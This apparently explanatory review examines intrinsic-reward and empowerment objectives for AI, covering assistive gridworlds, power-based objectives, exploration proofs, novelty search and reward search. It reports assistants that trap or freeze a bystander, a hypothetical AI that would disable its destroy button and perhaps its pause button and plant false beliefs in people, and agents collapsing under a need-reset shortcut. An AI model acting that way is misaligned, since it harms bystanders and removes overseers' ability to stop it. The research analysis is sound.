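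The researchers tried four kinds of assistant. One could push and pull boxes, one could only push them, and one had no body and could move any box. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for four steps. In the example grid for each kind, all four measures led the assistant to increase the user's options and reduce the bystander's. The assistant that could push and pull shut the bystander in a hallway with a box, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The fourth assistant learned to freeze the bystander more and more often.

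An objective that counts only the user's options gives the assistant no reason to avoid any of this. People in these grids can't walk through one another, so a bystander can get in the user's way. Suppose the user can reach ten squares if the assistant blocks the hallway and shuts the bystander in, and nine otherwise. Blocking the hallway then gains the user 0.15 bits. If it also reduces the squares the bystander can reach from ten to two, the bystander loses 2.32 bits, but the assistant ignores that loss.

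Yang and colleagues then moved the keys and goals around to make 110 versions of the grid with pushing and pulling. The assistant that maximised empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. The conflict therefore didn't depend on what the two people wanted, but the figures don't measure how often it would arise elsewhere, because every version had the same walls and boxes, a narrow hallway and a user who started trapped in a corner.

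An obvious fix is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 problem layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. Some loss to the user may be justified to avoid trapping someone else. Maximising the sum determines how much loss to accept by giving a bit of each person's empowerment equal weight, which is a judgement about fairness that is not part of the definition of empowerment.

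The assistants also estimated people's options by assuming that people move at random. Yang and colleagues defend this as a cautious assumption when an assistant doesn't know how someone will behave. But after 16 steps in the open, a random walker is typically only about four squares from the start, while someone with a destination can be 16 squares away. The assistants therefore undervalue distant places, which may be the ones people are trying to reach.

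### Rebuilding the objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to address several of these objections by replacing empowerment with a measure of how well people could achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't have to guess which goals people actually have. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) revise the measure and derive much of it from explicit axioms.

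For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability *C* that the person would achieve it if they tried, reduced if it would take a long time. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham use as examples, one person's score is

*X* = Σ *C*²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The person's power is log₂ *X*, in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a score of 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can choose among four outcomes but has only a 50% chance of achieving each has a score of 4 × 0.25 = 1, or zero bits. Without the square, both would have a score of 2. The square therefore expresses a preference for reliable options.

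To combine people, the AI calculates

*P* = −log₂ Σ (1/*X*)

with the sum running over everyone. If two people each have a score of 4, *P* is 1. If one has 2 and the other has 1,024, *P* is slightly less than 1, so the AI prefers the equal arrangement. Adding up bits, as Yang and colleagues' repair does, would favour the unequal one by 11 bits to 4.

This formula also protects a person's last choice, up to a point. If two people each have a score of 2 and one falls to 1, no gain to the other can make up for it. With three people, however, the AI would accept one person falling from 2 to 1 if the other two rose from 2 to 8. Designers can prevent this by raising each 1/*X* to a power ξ before adding. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to *k* others can't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice if everyone starts with the same score and *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting that choice against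 gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. At that setting, the AI would forgo enormous benefits for most people to secure a small benefit for the least powerful.

### What the new objective would do

The measure also includes a model of human error, which makes the AI limit the number of options it offers. Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose less accurately from longer menus. The best number of options is then about

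*k* = (*e*^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Here β measures how accurately the person chooses, and ζ, which was 2 in the example above, is the exponent on *C*. With β at 3, the AI would offer about 19 options if ζ is 2 and about ten if ζ is 3. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as it could, so the limit comes from the model of human error and the preference for reliability.

The same model makes the AI check instructions. In one example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and their goals lose 1% of their value with each step of delay. This person does best if the AI asks for confirmation once before acting. The AI also has a reason to commit publicly to how it will respond to commands, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do.

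Other consequences are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, it would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It might disable the pause button too if people relied on the AI heavily or seemed likely to pause it often. The AI would make these decisions using its own estimate of how much it helps, and people would have most reason to destroy it when that estimate was wrong. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate.

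Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid where a robot could fetch a key for a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This supports the claim that the objective can lead a robot to help a person without knowing their goal. The grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would divide power between people. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and leaves them to a companion paper.

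### How many principles are left?

Some of the additions follow from the aim of increasing people's power, while others need a separate justification.

| Ingredient | What it does | Does it follow from the aim of increasing power? |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors, habits and social norms | Counts what people would really manage to achieve | Yes, and researchers can check the model against behaviour |
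| Set of possible goals | Decides which differences in the world count | Any such measure needs one, but the designer chooses it |
| Reliability | Prefers a few certain options to many doubtful ones | No |
| Fairness across people | Gives more weight to those with little power | No |
| Two discount factors | Set the weight of goals achieved later and of people's power in the future | No |
| Steadiness over time | Discourages the AI from sacrificing power now for power later, or the reverse | No |
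| Caution about risk | Discourages gambles with people's power | No |
| Soft maximisation | Makes the AI choose high-scoring actions more often, but not always | No, it guards against errors in the measure |

Heitzig and Potham call six of the settings normative: those for reliability, fairness, steadiness and risk, and the two discount factors. The axioms still leave some choices to judgement. For example, they allow three ways of combining power over time, and Heitzig and Potham choose the one that favours steadiness because they want the AI to behave that way.

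Stating these judgements openly has merit because a critic can then dispute the value of ξ, or work out what it implies for eight billion people, which nobody can do with the word "empowerment" alone. But if an AI with this objective shared power fairly, it would do so because its designers had put fairness into the formula, rather than because fairness followed from a single principle.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals people have and gives those more weight. This would help with short-term wants, much as Cannell's own suggestion would. But it would also require the AI to learn what people value, which Cannell had hoped it could largely avoid.

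## Do the policies that maximise exploration rewards explore?

Researchers wanted most intrinsic rewards to produce exploration, a more modest aim than helping people. But it is easy to define exploration in a way that makes the test circular. If exploring means visiting unfamiliar places, a reward for visiting them produces exploration by definition. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Scott Viteri, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Clark Barrett define exploration without mentioning any reward, then work out exactly which policies score highest on each reward. In one simple environment, the policies that maximise novelty, surprise and empowerment all miss evidence that another policy collects. Rewards for gaining information do better, but only under certain conditions.

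### Reproducing another agent's log

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by their logs, the records of actions and observations that the policies produce. Suppose two robots follow different policies in the same world, and an analyst wants to use the first robot's log to write one that could have come from the second. The analyst knows both policies and the rules of every possible world, but not which world is real, and may make random choices. If the analyst can do this to any desired accuracy, whichever world is real, the first robot explored at least as well as the second. If it is also impossible to do the same in reverse, starting from the second robot's log, the first robot explored strictly better.

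Let *E*(*Q*) be the probabilities of the first robot's possible logs in world *Q*, and *T*(*Q*) the probabilities of the second robot's. A decoder *G* is the analyst's rule for turning one log into another, and it has to be the same rule in every world. The error is

δ(*E*, *T*) = min over *G* of max over *Q* of ½ Σ |*GE*(*Q*) − *T*(*Q*)|

with the sum running over all the logs the analyst might write. For example, if the second robot's log always contains "yes" in one world and "no" in another, and the first robot's log gives no clue, the analyst can only guess. A coin toss gives an error of ½ × (½ + ½), or ½, in both worlds, and any other rule does worse in one of them.

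One policy explores at least as well as a second if, for every length of the second policy's log, this error falls to zero as the first policy's log grows. The criterion allows the agent as much extra time as it needs.

### The alarm

The main example is a machine whose alarm may go off a single time, after a delay the agent doesn't know, or may stay silent forever. There is one possible world for each delay and one for "never". On the first step the agent chooses a permanent mode:

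- Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then leaves the display off.
- Play keeps the display running. The agent picks one of two digits by pressing a button, and the machine picks one of two colours at random.

Display readings alternate with alarm readings, and the agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

An analyst who has the inspecting agent's log can reproduce any log from play mode by copying the alarm readings, working out which buttons the other policy would press, and tossing coins for the colours. The analyst can't reproduce the inspecting agent's log from a play-mode log. If a playing agent has heard nothing for a million steps, its log is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. The analyst must give the same answer in both cases, so the error is at least ½ in one of them. For an agent that inspects with probability *s*, the error is (1 − *s*)/2,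 however long it collects data. An agent that always inspects therefore explores strictly better than one that sometimes doesn't.

### Why novelty and surprise favour the display

The machine reports everything with four labels, one for each combination of digit and colour. It uses one of these labels for both a blank display and a silent alarm, so an inspecting agent sees that label at all but at most two steps.

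A count bonus gives a reward of 1/√(*N* + 1) for a label the agent has already seen *N* times. Over 10,000 steps, an inspecting agent can collect at most about 201. An agent that chooses play and keeps pressing the same button sees three labels often, and collects about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that every top-scoring policy skips inspection when the scoring horizon is 64 steps or more. The number 64 is convenient for the proof and may not be the exact threshold. If the rewards continue forever without discounting, every policy has an infinite total reward and an average reward of zero, so all policies tie and the agent has no reason to inspect.

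A surprise reward pays −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. The agent starts by giving a probability of one half to "never", a quarter to the first alarm reading, an eighth to the second, and so on. Its average rewards for the first three steps, in bits, are:

| Step | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a mode | 2 | 2 |
| First display reading | 0 | 1 |
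| First alarm reading | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Each later display reading gives another bit of reward in play mode and none after inspection. Even the alarm gives more reward in play mode, because the agent hasn't yet learned whether it will ring. The policies that skip inspection therefore maximise the reward for every discount factor between 0 and 1. They also maximise a reward based on squared prediction error, which prediction-error curiosity uses. The agent already makes the best predictions its evidence allows, so a better model would not remove its attraction to play mode, just as it would not with a noisy television.

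### Half a bit per step

For empowerment, Viteri and colleagues imagine that the agent fixes a sequence of actions in advance and then looks only at the final observation. In play mode, when that observation comes from the display, the last button press decides the digit and chance decides the colour. If the agent picks the button at random, all four labels are equally likely and the observation has an entropy of 2 bits. Someone who knows which button the agent pressed is still uncertain about the colour, which accounts for 1 bit. The mutual information is

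*I* = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

This is the highest possible value, because the agent controls only a choice between two digits. Empowerment is zero at an alarm reading, where the agent's actions change nothing, and at every step after inspection.

An agent in play mode therefore collects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, an average of half a bit per step. If the agent inspects with probability *s*, the average is (1 − *s*)/2, which is highest when it never inspects. This holds for action sequences of any length, and with discounting as well as averaging. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one action at a time, play yields about 4.7 bits more than inspection.

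The agent also lacks the curiosity that Cannell expected empowerment to produce, because knowing what the alarm will do gives it no extra control over the machine. Empowerment rewards having a working display, and although the analyst can reproduce what the inspecting agent's display would have shown, they can't make it work again.

### Is the standard too strict?

The verdict on these three rewards depends on requiring the analyst to succeed in every possible world. After ten silent alarm readings, the agent assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to the alarm ever ringing, so an analyst who answered "never" would almost always be right. If we averaged the error over the agent's starting beliefs instead of taking the error in the worst world, the playing agent would in the long run do as well as the inspecting one.

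A small change to the machine removes this objection. Suppose the alarm never rings, and inspection instead reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, which the machine shows only once. Both answers are equally likely. All three rewards would still favour the display, though the count bonus would do so only over a long enough horizon. The playing agent would never learn the answer, so its average error would stay at ½.

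### Rewards for variety

Viteri and colleagues give separate examples for three rewards that depend on the states an agent reaches. Each example has two possible worlds, which differ in one unknown bit, and an action that reveals that bit. Because there are only two worlds, these results don't depend on alarms that might ring arbitrarily late.

One is the maximum occupancy principle, from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, which rewards an agent for varied actions and varied outcomes. As *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* explains it, the principle treats rewarding states as a means to go on living and exploring, instead of treating exploration as a means to reward. In the example, the agent can read the bit or move to one of two other states at random, after which nothing more happens. If it reads with probability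 *p*, its score in bits is

*h*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)

Here *h*(*p*) is the entropy of its choice, and 1 − *p* is the average entropy of the outcome. Always reading scores 0, never reading scores 1, and choosing by a fair coin toss scores 1.5. The maximum is about 1.58, at *p* = ⅓. The best policy therefore fails to read the bit two times in three. The analyst can guess in those cases and will be wrong half the time, so the error is ⅓.

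State-visitation entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over states, averaged across runs. In a world with three states, the agent can test an unknown bit or move at random. The test sends it to one of two states, depending on the bit, while the random move sends it to either state with equal probability. The agent then stays there. The random move spreads visits more evenly, so every top-scoring policy chooses it, and the agent learns nothing about the bit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random move scores 1.37 bits and the test scores 0.47.

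The last reward comes from a method called *Diversity Is All You Need*, which trains several "skills" so that an observer can tell from the agent's state which skill it is using. The example has two skills and three opening moves, one that reads the bit and two that lead to labelled states. The agent can score the maximum without reading the bit by sending each skill to its own labelled state. It can also score the maximum if one skill reads the bit, but not if both do, because they would reach the same state and the observer could not tell them apart. An agent that maximises this reward therefore reads the bit at most half the time.

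As their formulas describe, all three rewards are maximised when the agent's actions, locations or skills are as varied as possible, but the agent need not learn anything about the world from that variety.

### When smaller updates pay more

Another approach is to reward changes in the agent's beliefs. If *q* is the probability of a world before an observation and *p* its probability afterwards, four such rewards are:

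- information gain, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*);
- Brier gain, Σ (*p* − *q*)², which takes its name from a measure of forecasting accuracy;
- Hellinger movement, Σ (√*p* − √*q*)²;
- absolute movement, Σ |*p* − *q*|.

With any discount factor between 0 and 1, the best policy for each of them inspects the alarm. A different example separates them. There are 16 equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the totals are:

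| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute movement | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The absolute movement reward shows how the reversal happens. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds. These lose a total probability of ½ and the other half gain ½, so the reward is 1 per bit. Learning everything at once raises the true world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers all the others to zero, so the reward is 15/16 + 15/16 = 15/8. No single update can give a reward above 2, so an agent does better by spreading its learning over several updates, even if it learns less. Both movement rewards still favour the three bits with a discount factor of 0.9.

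Information gain and Brier gain avoid this because their expected totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end. For Brier gain, the total is the average increase in Σ *p*². This sum starts at 1/16 and ends at 1 if the agent learns everything, or at ½ if two worlds remain, however many updates it takes.

### When rewards for information succeed

Researchers had distinguished noise from information before this work. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that an earlier agent of his, which sought observations it had considered unlikely, could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Seeking unlikely observations works in a deterministic world, because an observation can surprise the agent only if it doesn't yet know which world it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction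 and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that such agents eventually behave optimally in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate, but that noise distracts them in random ones.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) replaces surprise with information gain. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information and learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. Their guarantee covers what the agent could still do from its current position. Viteri and colleagues also count opportunities the agent has already lost, such as the chance to inspect at the start.

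On this stricter standard, they prove that every strict improvement in exploration raises total undiscounted information gain and Brier gain, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. The second condition ensures that if the average error is small, the error in every world is small too. For example, if each of 16 worlds has probability 1/16 and the average error is 0.001, the error in any one world is at most 0.016.

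With infinitely many worlds there may be no such limit, because worlds can have probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. In the alarm environment, every policy eventually collects the same undiscounted total of 2 bits, so inspection and play tie. With discounting or a finite horizon, inspection again earns more. The guarantee extends to some infinite classes of worlds, but they must include the limit of any sequence of worlds that become more and more alike. As the alarm rings later and later, the alarm worlds approach one where inspection indicates that an alarm will ring but it never does, and the class doesn't include that world.

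Information gain also requires a list of possible worlds, and what counts as noise depends on the designer's list. The colours on the display are noise because every world produces them by the same random rule. If the designer treated each possible sequence of colours as a separate world, watching the display would reveal which world was real. The inspecting agent could then no longer reproduce the playing agent's log, so neither agent would explore strictly better than the other.

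A reward calculated from the log alone can't make this distinction. In an example about compression progress, one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit and the other shows the result of a coin toss. Every later observation repeats the first. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, swapping the buttons doesn't change the probability of any log. A compressor that isn't given the arrangement of the buttons therefore assigns each policy the same expected score in both arrangements. Viteri and colleagues prove that in at least one arrangement, some policy that presses the uninformative button first gets the maximum expected score. A compressor given the arrangement might score the policies differently.

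For any class of worlds, they also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the errors in reproducing an infinite list of other logs, with weights chosen by the designer. No algorithm can calculate it for every policy, because a policy might, for instance, wait to read an unknown bit until some unrelated program stops running, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will stop. Even this score can't make an agent learn everything if the world lets the agent read only one of two bits.

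### Twenty-two small classes of worlds

To see whether such a score helps over a few steps, Viteri and colleagues calculated policies for 22 classes of four or eight worlds, each with two actions and two possible observations. Two of the objectives used the new criterion directly. One minimised the average error in reproducing all 128 fixed three-step plans, and the other minimised the largest error. Each plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. The researchers then tested each three-step policy on the hardest of the 32,768 four-step plans.

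The policy with the smallest average error did better than the Brier policy in 18 classes, tied in two and did worse in two. Some advantage is unsurprising, since the test measured the same kind of error that the policy had minimised. In 15 classes, it did worse than a policy that minimised the largest error while keeping at least as much Brier gain.

In another comparison, the researchers gave the policies more steps. The table shows in how many of the 22 classes each method could reproduce six reference logs with an error of at most 0.02. These logs came from the three-step policies the six methods had selected.

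| Method | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier gain | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Smallest average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The objectives rank differently at four steps than at five, so neither kind is better at every length. The researchers also designed some of the comparisons after looking at these cases. An earlier benchmark, with a pass mark set in advance, measured how well the policies supported guesses about which world was real. The new objective tied with Brier gain in five classes, lost to it in the other five and failed the test. The study is therefore weak evidence that the new criterion makes a better practical objective, though this does not affect the proofs about the other rewards.

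### Agents that still have to learn

The proofs describe policies that already maximise their reward, in environments built to separate one reward from another. They don't show how often such failures occur elsewhere, or what an agent does while it is still learning. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated learning agents in randomly generated networks of rooms and corridors, most with 100 states. They measured how many states an agent found, how accurately it learned the effects of its actions, and how evenly it visited the states.

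Agents that sought surprise were among the best at finding states and learning the rules. In environments with a room where actions had partly random effects, they tended to learn a good deal about the rest of the environment and then stay in that room, like the maze robot that explores until it finds the flickering lamp. Agents that sought empowerment did badly throughout, because they calculated it from what they had learned so far, and unfamiliar places seemed to offer them little control.

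Across 135 further classes of environment, information gain was the best single reward on average for finding states and learning the rules, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. The ranking changed with the layout. Novelty was among the best rewards for finding new states when the states formed a line with many routes back to one small room, but among the worst when the line became a branching tree. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures, which favours combining the rewards over using either alone.

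## How much of the result comes from the designer's other choices?

After writing down an objective, a designer still has to decide what the agent observes, what it believes at the start and which events the reward counts. These choices can build in knowledge of the desired behaviour. For example, adding a bank of lights to the state kept an empowerment-seeking agent in its corner.

### Telling a robot which differences matter

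Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, tested their reward for distinguishable skills on simulated robots. At the start of each run the program picks a skill *z* at random, and a neural network called the discriminator tries to identify the skill from each state *s* that the robot reaches. The robot's reward is

*r* = log₂ *q*(*z*|*s*) − log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the chance of picking that skill, and *q*(*z*|*s*) is the probability the discriminator gives it. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator gives every skill the same probability and 5.64 bits if it gives the correct skill a probability of 1. The method also favours skills that act as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable.

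Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, and a one-legged robot learned to hop. A four-legged robot called the ant learned to walk, but only in curves. None of the ant's skills scored above 1,000 on the standard test of running forwards, which is about what untrained skills score by doing nothing.

The ant's state consists of 111 numbers, so the discriminator could tell fifty skills apart even if the ant just stood still in fifty different poses. The researchers also set the ant a harder task, walking to five points in a fixed order, with a second network choosing which skill to use. In one version, they gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass. Changing pose then makes little difference, so the skills have to take the ant to different places. This version did better, but Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it adds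 supervision, and they used it in no other experiment. The objective produced walking without this help, but the improvement in navigation came from the designers' knowledge that position matters.

Even the constant in the formula, −log₂ *p*(*z*), affects behaviour. Without it, the reward is never above zero, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. Adding it keeps the reward at or above zero as long as the discriminator does at least as well as guessing. This encourages the hopping robot to stay upright, because its episode ends when it falls. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest removing the constant for tasks where a quick finish is desirable, so the designer has to know the task to decide whether to include it.

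### What counts as new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to control robots, selecting the networks that behaved most differently from earlier ones. They called the method novelty search. A robot's novelty is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours among the behaviours already found:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μ*ᵢ*)

If *k* is 3 and the nearest behaviours are 1, 2 and 6 metres away, the novelty is the average of those distances, 3. In a maze with dead ends close to the goal, novelty search found the goal in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded getting closer to it. Two-legged robots evolved for novelty also walked significantly further than robots evolved to walk.

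The novelty formula doesn't include the goal, but the designer has to define the distance between behaviours. If the designer describes a walking robot's behaviour by where it finishes, all the ways of falling over at one spot count as the same behaviour. Once earlier robots have fallen everywhere nearby, a new robot has to walk to score well. If the designer uses the robot's final pose instead, new robots can keep scoring well by falling over in new poses. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure "must be fitted to the domain", and recommend novelty search for problems where behaviour can be described intuitively.

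*Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration* (Velez and Clune, 2014) argues that novelty search doesn't get lost among endless possibilities because designers usually describe behaviour with only a few numbers. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that relying on such descriptions makes it hard to assess novelty search on its own. One can ask which description leads to more diverse behaviour, but measuring that diversity requires another description.

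Novelty search doesn't always need a carefully chosen description of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley report that their maze result held when they used descriptions with more dimensions. Gomes (2013) found that simple summaries were enough for a task in which robots shared a resource, although novelty search can waste much of its effort on behaviour that is new but useless. *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016) reports that descriptions that adapted automatically did better in simulated mazes than ones written by hand. A designer can therefore automate the description, but the search still depends on how behaviour is described.

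### Should an agent that avoids surprise sit in the dark?

The free-energy principle, whose leading proponent is the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise is −log₂ of an observation's probability, as in the surprise reward, but here the agent tries to reduce it. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so an agent can limit its surprise by reducing its free energy. Critics point out that a dark, silent room is maximally predictable, so an agent that minimised surprise should apparently find one and stay there, which people and most animals do not do.

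Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate the objection that an agent that minimises surprise should stay in a dark room. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. If an agent's model gives light a probability of 0.99 at every moment and darkness 0.01, a moment of darkness has a surprise of 6.64 bits and a moment of light only 0.014, so the agent leaves the room. A cave animal with the opposite expectations stays. Both agents minimise surprise, so we can predict which one will leave only if we know what each expects.

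Chris Thornton makes the same point with four robot cameras at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently, and all of them see a pink blob:

- A camera that reasons about light and solid shapes moves around to sharpen the blob's outline, and crashes into a barrier.
- A camera that uses only the statistics of the image finds blobs normal and does nothing.
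- A camera that expects texture wanders off and ends up watching a tartan flag.
- A camera that understands football recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston answers that evolution, or the cameras' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy for its environment. On this view, the same principle also produces the expectations, over a longer time. Andy Clark objects that someone still has to specify the environment and the period, and that many kinds of animal live successfully in the same wood. Friston's answer also helps less with machines than with animals. Of the four cameras, the one that does nothing has the lowest surprise, at least for this image, so a designer who wanted good footage would have to select for that directly.

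Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that Friston's reply risks explaining nothing. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not stay, then by the same reasoning they dance because they predict that they will not keep still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky asked why children imitate the noises of cars with nobody there to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this answer is either false or so loose that it fits any behaviour. Appealing to hunger does not help either. The philosopher Colin Klein notes that someone lying in a dark room could predict quite accurately that they would get hungrier and then die.

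*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, is the best reply from the principle's defenders. They say that organisms begin with optimistic predictions, such as having enough glucose in the blood even during a famine, and act to make them true. Some predictions are firm, while others change with evidence, as when a child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics finds that she is not. In their view, once a scientist has specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, "everything else must follow" from minimising prediction error over the long term. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that this long-term minimisation makes an agent curious, so it leaves the dark room.

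This answers the charge of triviality if the scientist fixes the expectations before observing the behaviour, but it also means that the principle needs those expectations to make a prediction. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly concludes from the mathematics that what minimises free energy depends on whether the modeller gives the agent preferences. Curiosity alone doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that could stay in the dark forever would have no later errors for exploration to prevent.

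The appeal to optimism, which Sun and Firestone call elegant in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, works only if the optimistic predictions are the ones that drive action. A student who expects to fail an exam could make that prediction come true by not studying, yet many such students study. An AI's designer would have to choose which predictions the agent should hold on to, and including "people are alive and well" among them would build the good behaviour into the agent's starting beliefs.

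### Rewards selected for their results

Some researchers choose the reward by the results it produces. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) define the optimal reward as the one, from a set of candidates, that leads a given learning agent to the highest average fitness across a range of environments. A fitness function scores the agent's whole life, but the agent has no access to it and learns only from the reward.

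In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, and the best one penalised thirst. When the agent was hungry, it received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Rewards that made drinking too attractive did worse, because the agent then ate too rarely.

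Another experiment produced something that looked like curiosity. The grid held two boxes, which contained no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised opening a box less than wandering about hungry, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes. When food began to appear in them, it had already learned to open them. The search had chosen that reward function because the boxes later contained food, though someone who saw only the first half might conclude that the agent liked to play.

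### A search over four drives

Chase Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* applies this approach and tests the winner outside the environments used to select it. Each candidate reward has four needs, which the agent relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. Every need *h* starts at 0.5. Events reduce it, and it may refill over time. The agent's drive is

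*V* = Σ *w h*²

where *w* is the weight of each need, and the reward at each step is the fall in *V*. In the winning candidate, for example, picking something up has a weight of 0.632. The first pickup reduces that need from 0.5 to 0 and so earns 0.632 × 0.25, or 0.158. The need never refills, so later pickups in the same episode earn nothing.

Each need has a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, so the designer has twelve numbers to choose. Metoyer ran two searches, each trying 120 combinations of these numbers. One picked combinations at random, and the other worked in twelve rounds, using the results of each round to choose the next. He tested every combination on two small grid tasks in which the agent needs a key to open a door. He published the search procedure and all the final tests before he had any search results.

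The final test used a task that neither search had included, with several doors, only one of them locked. UnlockPickup is one of the two tasks used in the searches. The agent received the task reward in every case. The learning score below is the average success rate over all of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

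| Reward added to the task reward | Unseen task: score | Unseen task: runs solved | UnlockPickup: score | UnlockPickup: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 | 0.003 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 | 0.006 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 | 0.294 | 3 of 20 |
| Winner of the adaptive search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 | 0.349 | 8 of 20 |
| Hand-designed | 0.768 | 20 of 20 | 0.073 | 1 of 20 |

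The adaptive search's winner beat the first three rivals on the unseen task, as Metoyer had predicted. This is good evidence, though from only one task, that a reward built from generic events can help on a new task. The hand-designed reward did much better there, but on that task it counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it counted any pickup and any door, it solved one run in 20.

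These figures are some evidence that knowing which events matter helped more than searching for good weights, but not proof. The two rewards also differed in another way, since the hand-designed reward's need to open a door refilled and the searched reward's did not. Metoyer suggests that, under the searched reward, the agent may have used up the reward for opening doors on the first door it opened, before it reached the locked one. He did not test this, and the comparison with the hand-designed reward was not among his registered tests.

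Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks, using the winner of the adaptive search, and gave half of them an extra action that set all four needs to zero without changing anything in the grid. The extra action lowered the learning score from 0.829 to 0.136 and the number of solved runs from 20 out of 20 to 4. Metoyer had predicted this drop, because taking the action on the first step gives a reward of about 0.64, the most the drives can provide in an episode.

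Late in training, the agents used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random among their seven actions. A plausible explanation for the collapse is that once the needs were at zero, the reward no longer encouraged the agents to seek keys and doors. An agent could have reset its needs once and then solved the task, collecting most of both rewards. The collapse is therefore evidence about what training produces, not about which policy scores highest.

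The result fits Singh and colleagues' definition, in which a reward is optimal only for a given range of environments. Metoyer writes that a search can select only against failures that are present in its environments. None of the environments in his searches had a reset action, so a candidate could not lose points for being vulnerable to one.

### Counting choices in bits

One way to measure this kind of selection is to count the alternatives. Choosing one of *N* settings after seeing their results supplies at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so choosing the best of 32 supplies up to 5 bits. The choice among 3,240 rewards for the hungry agent supplied up to 11.7 bits, and the choice among 54,000 for the agent with the boxes supplied up to 15.7.

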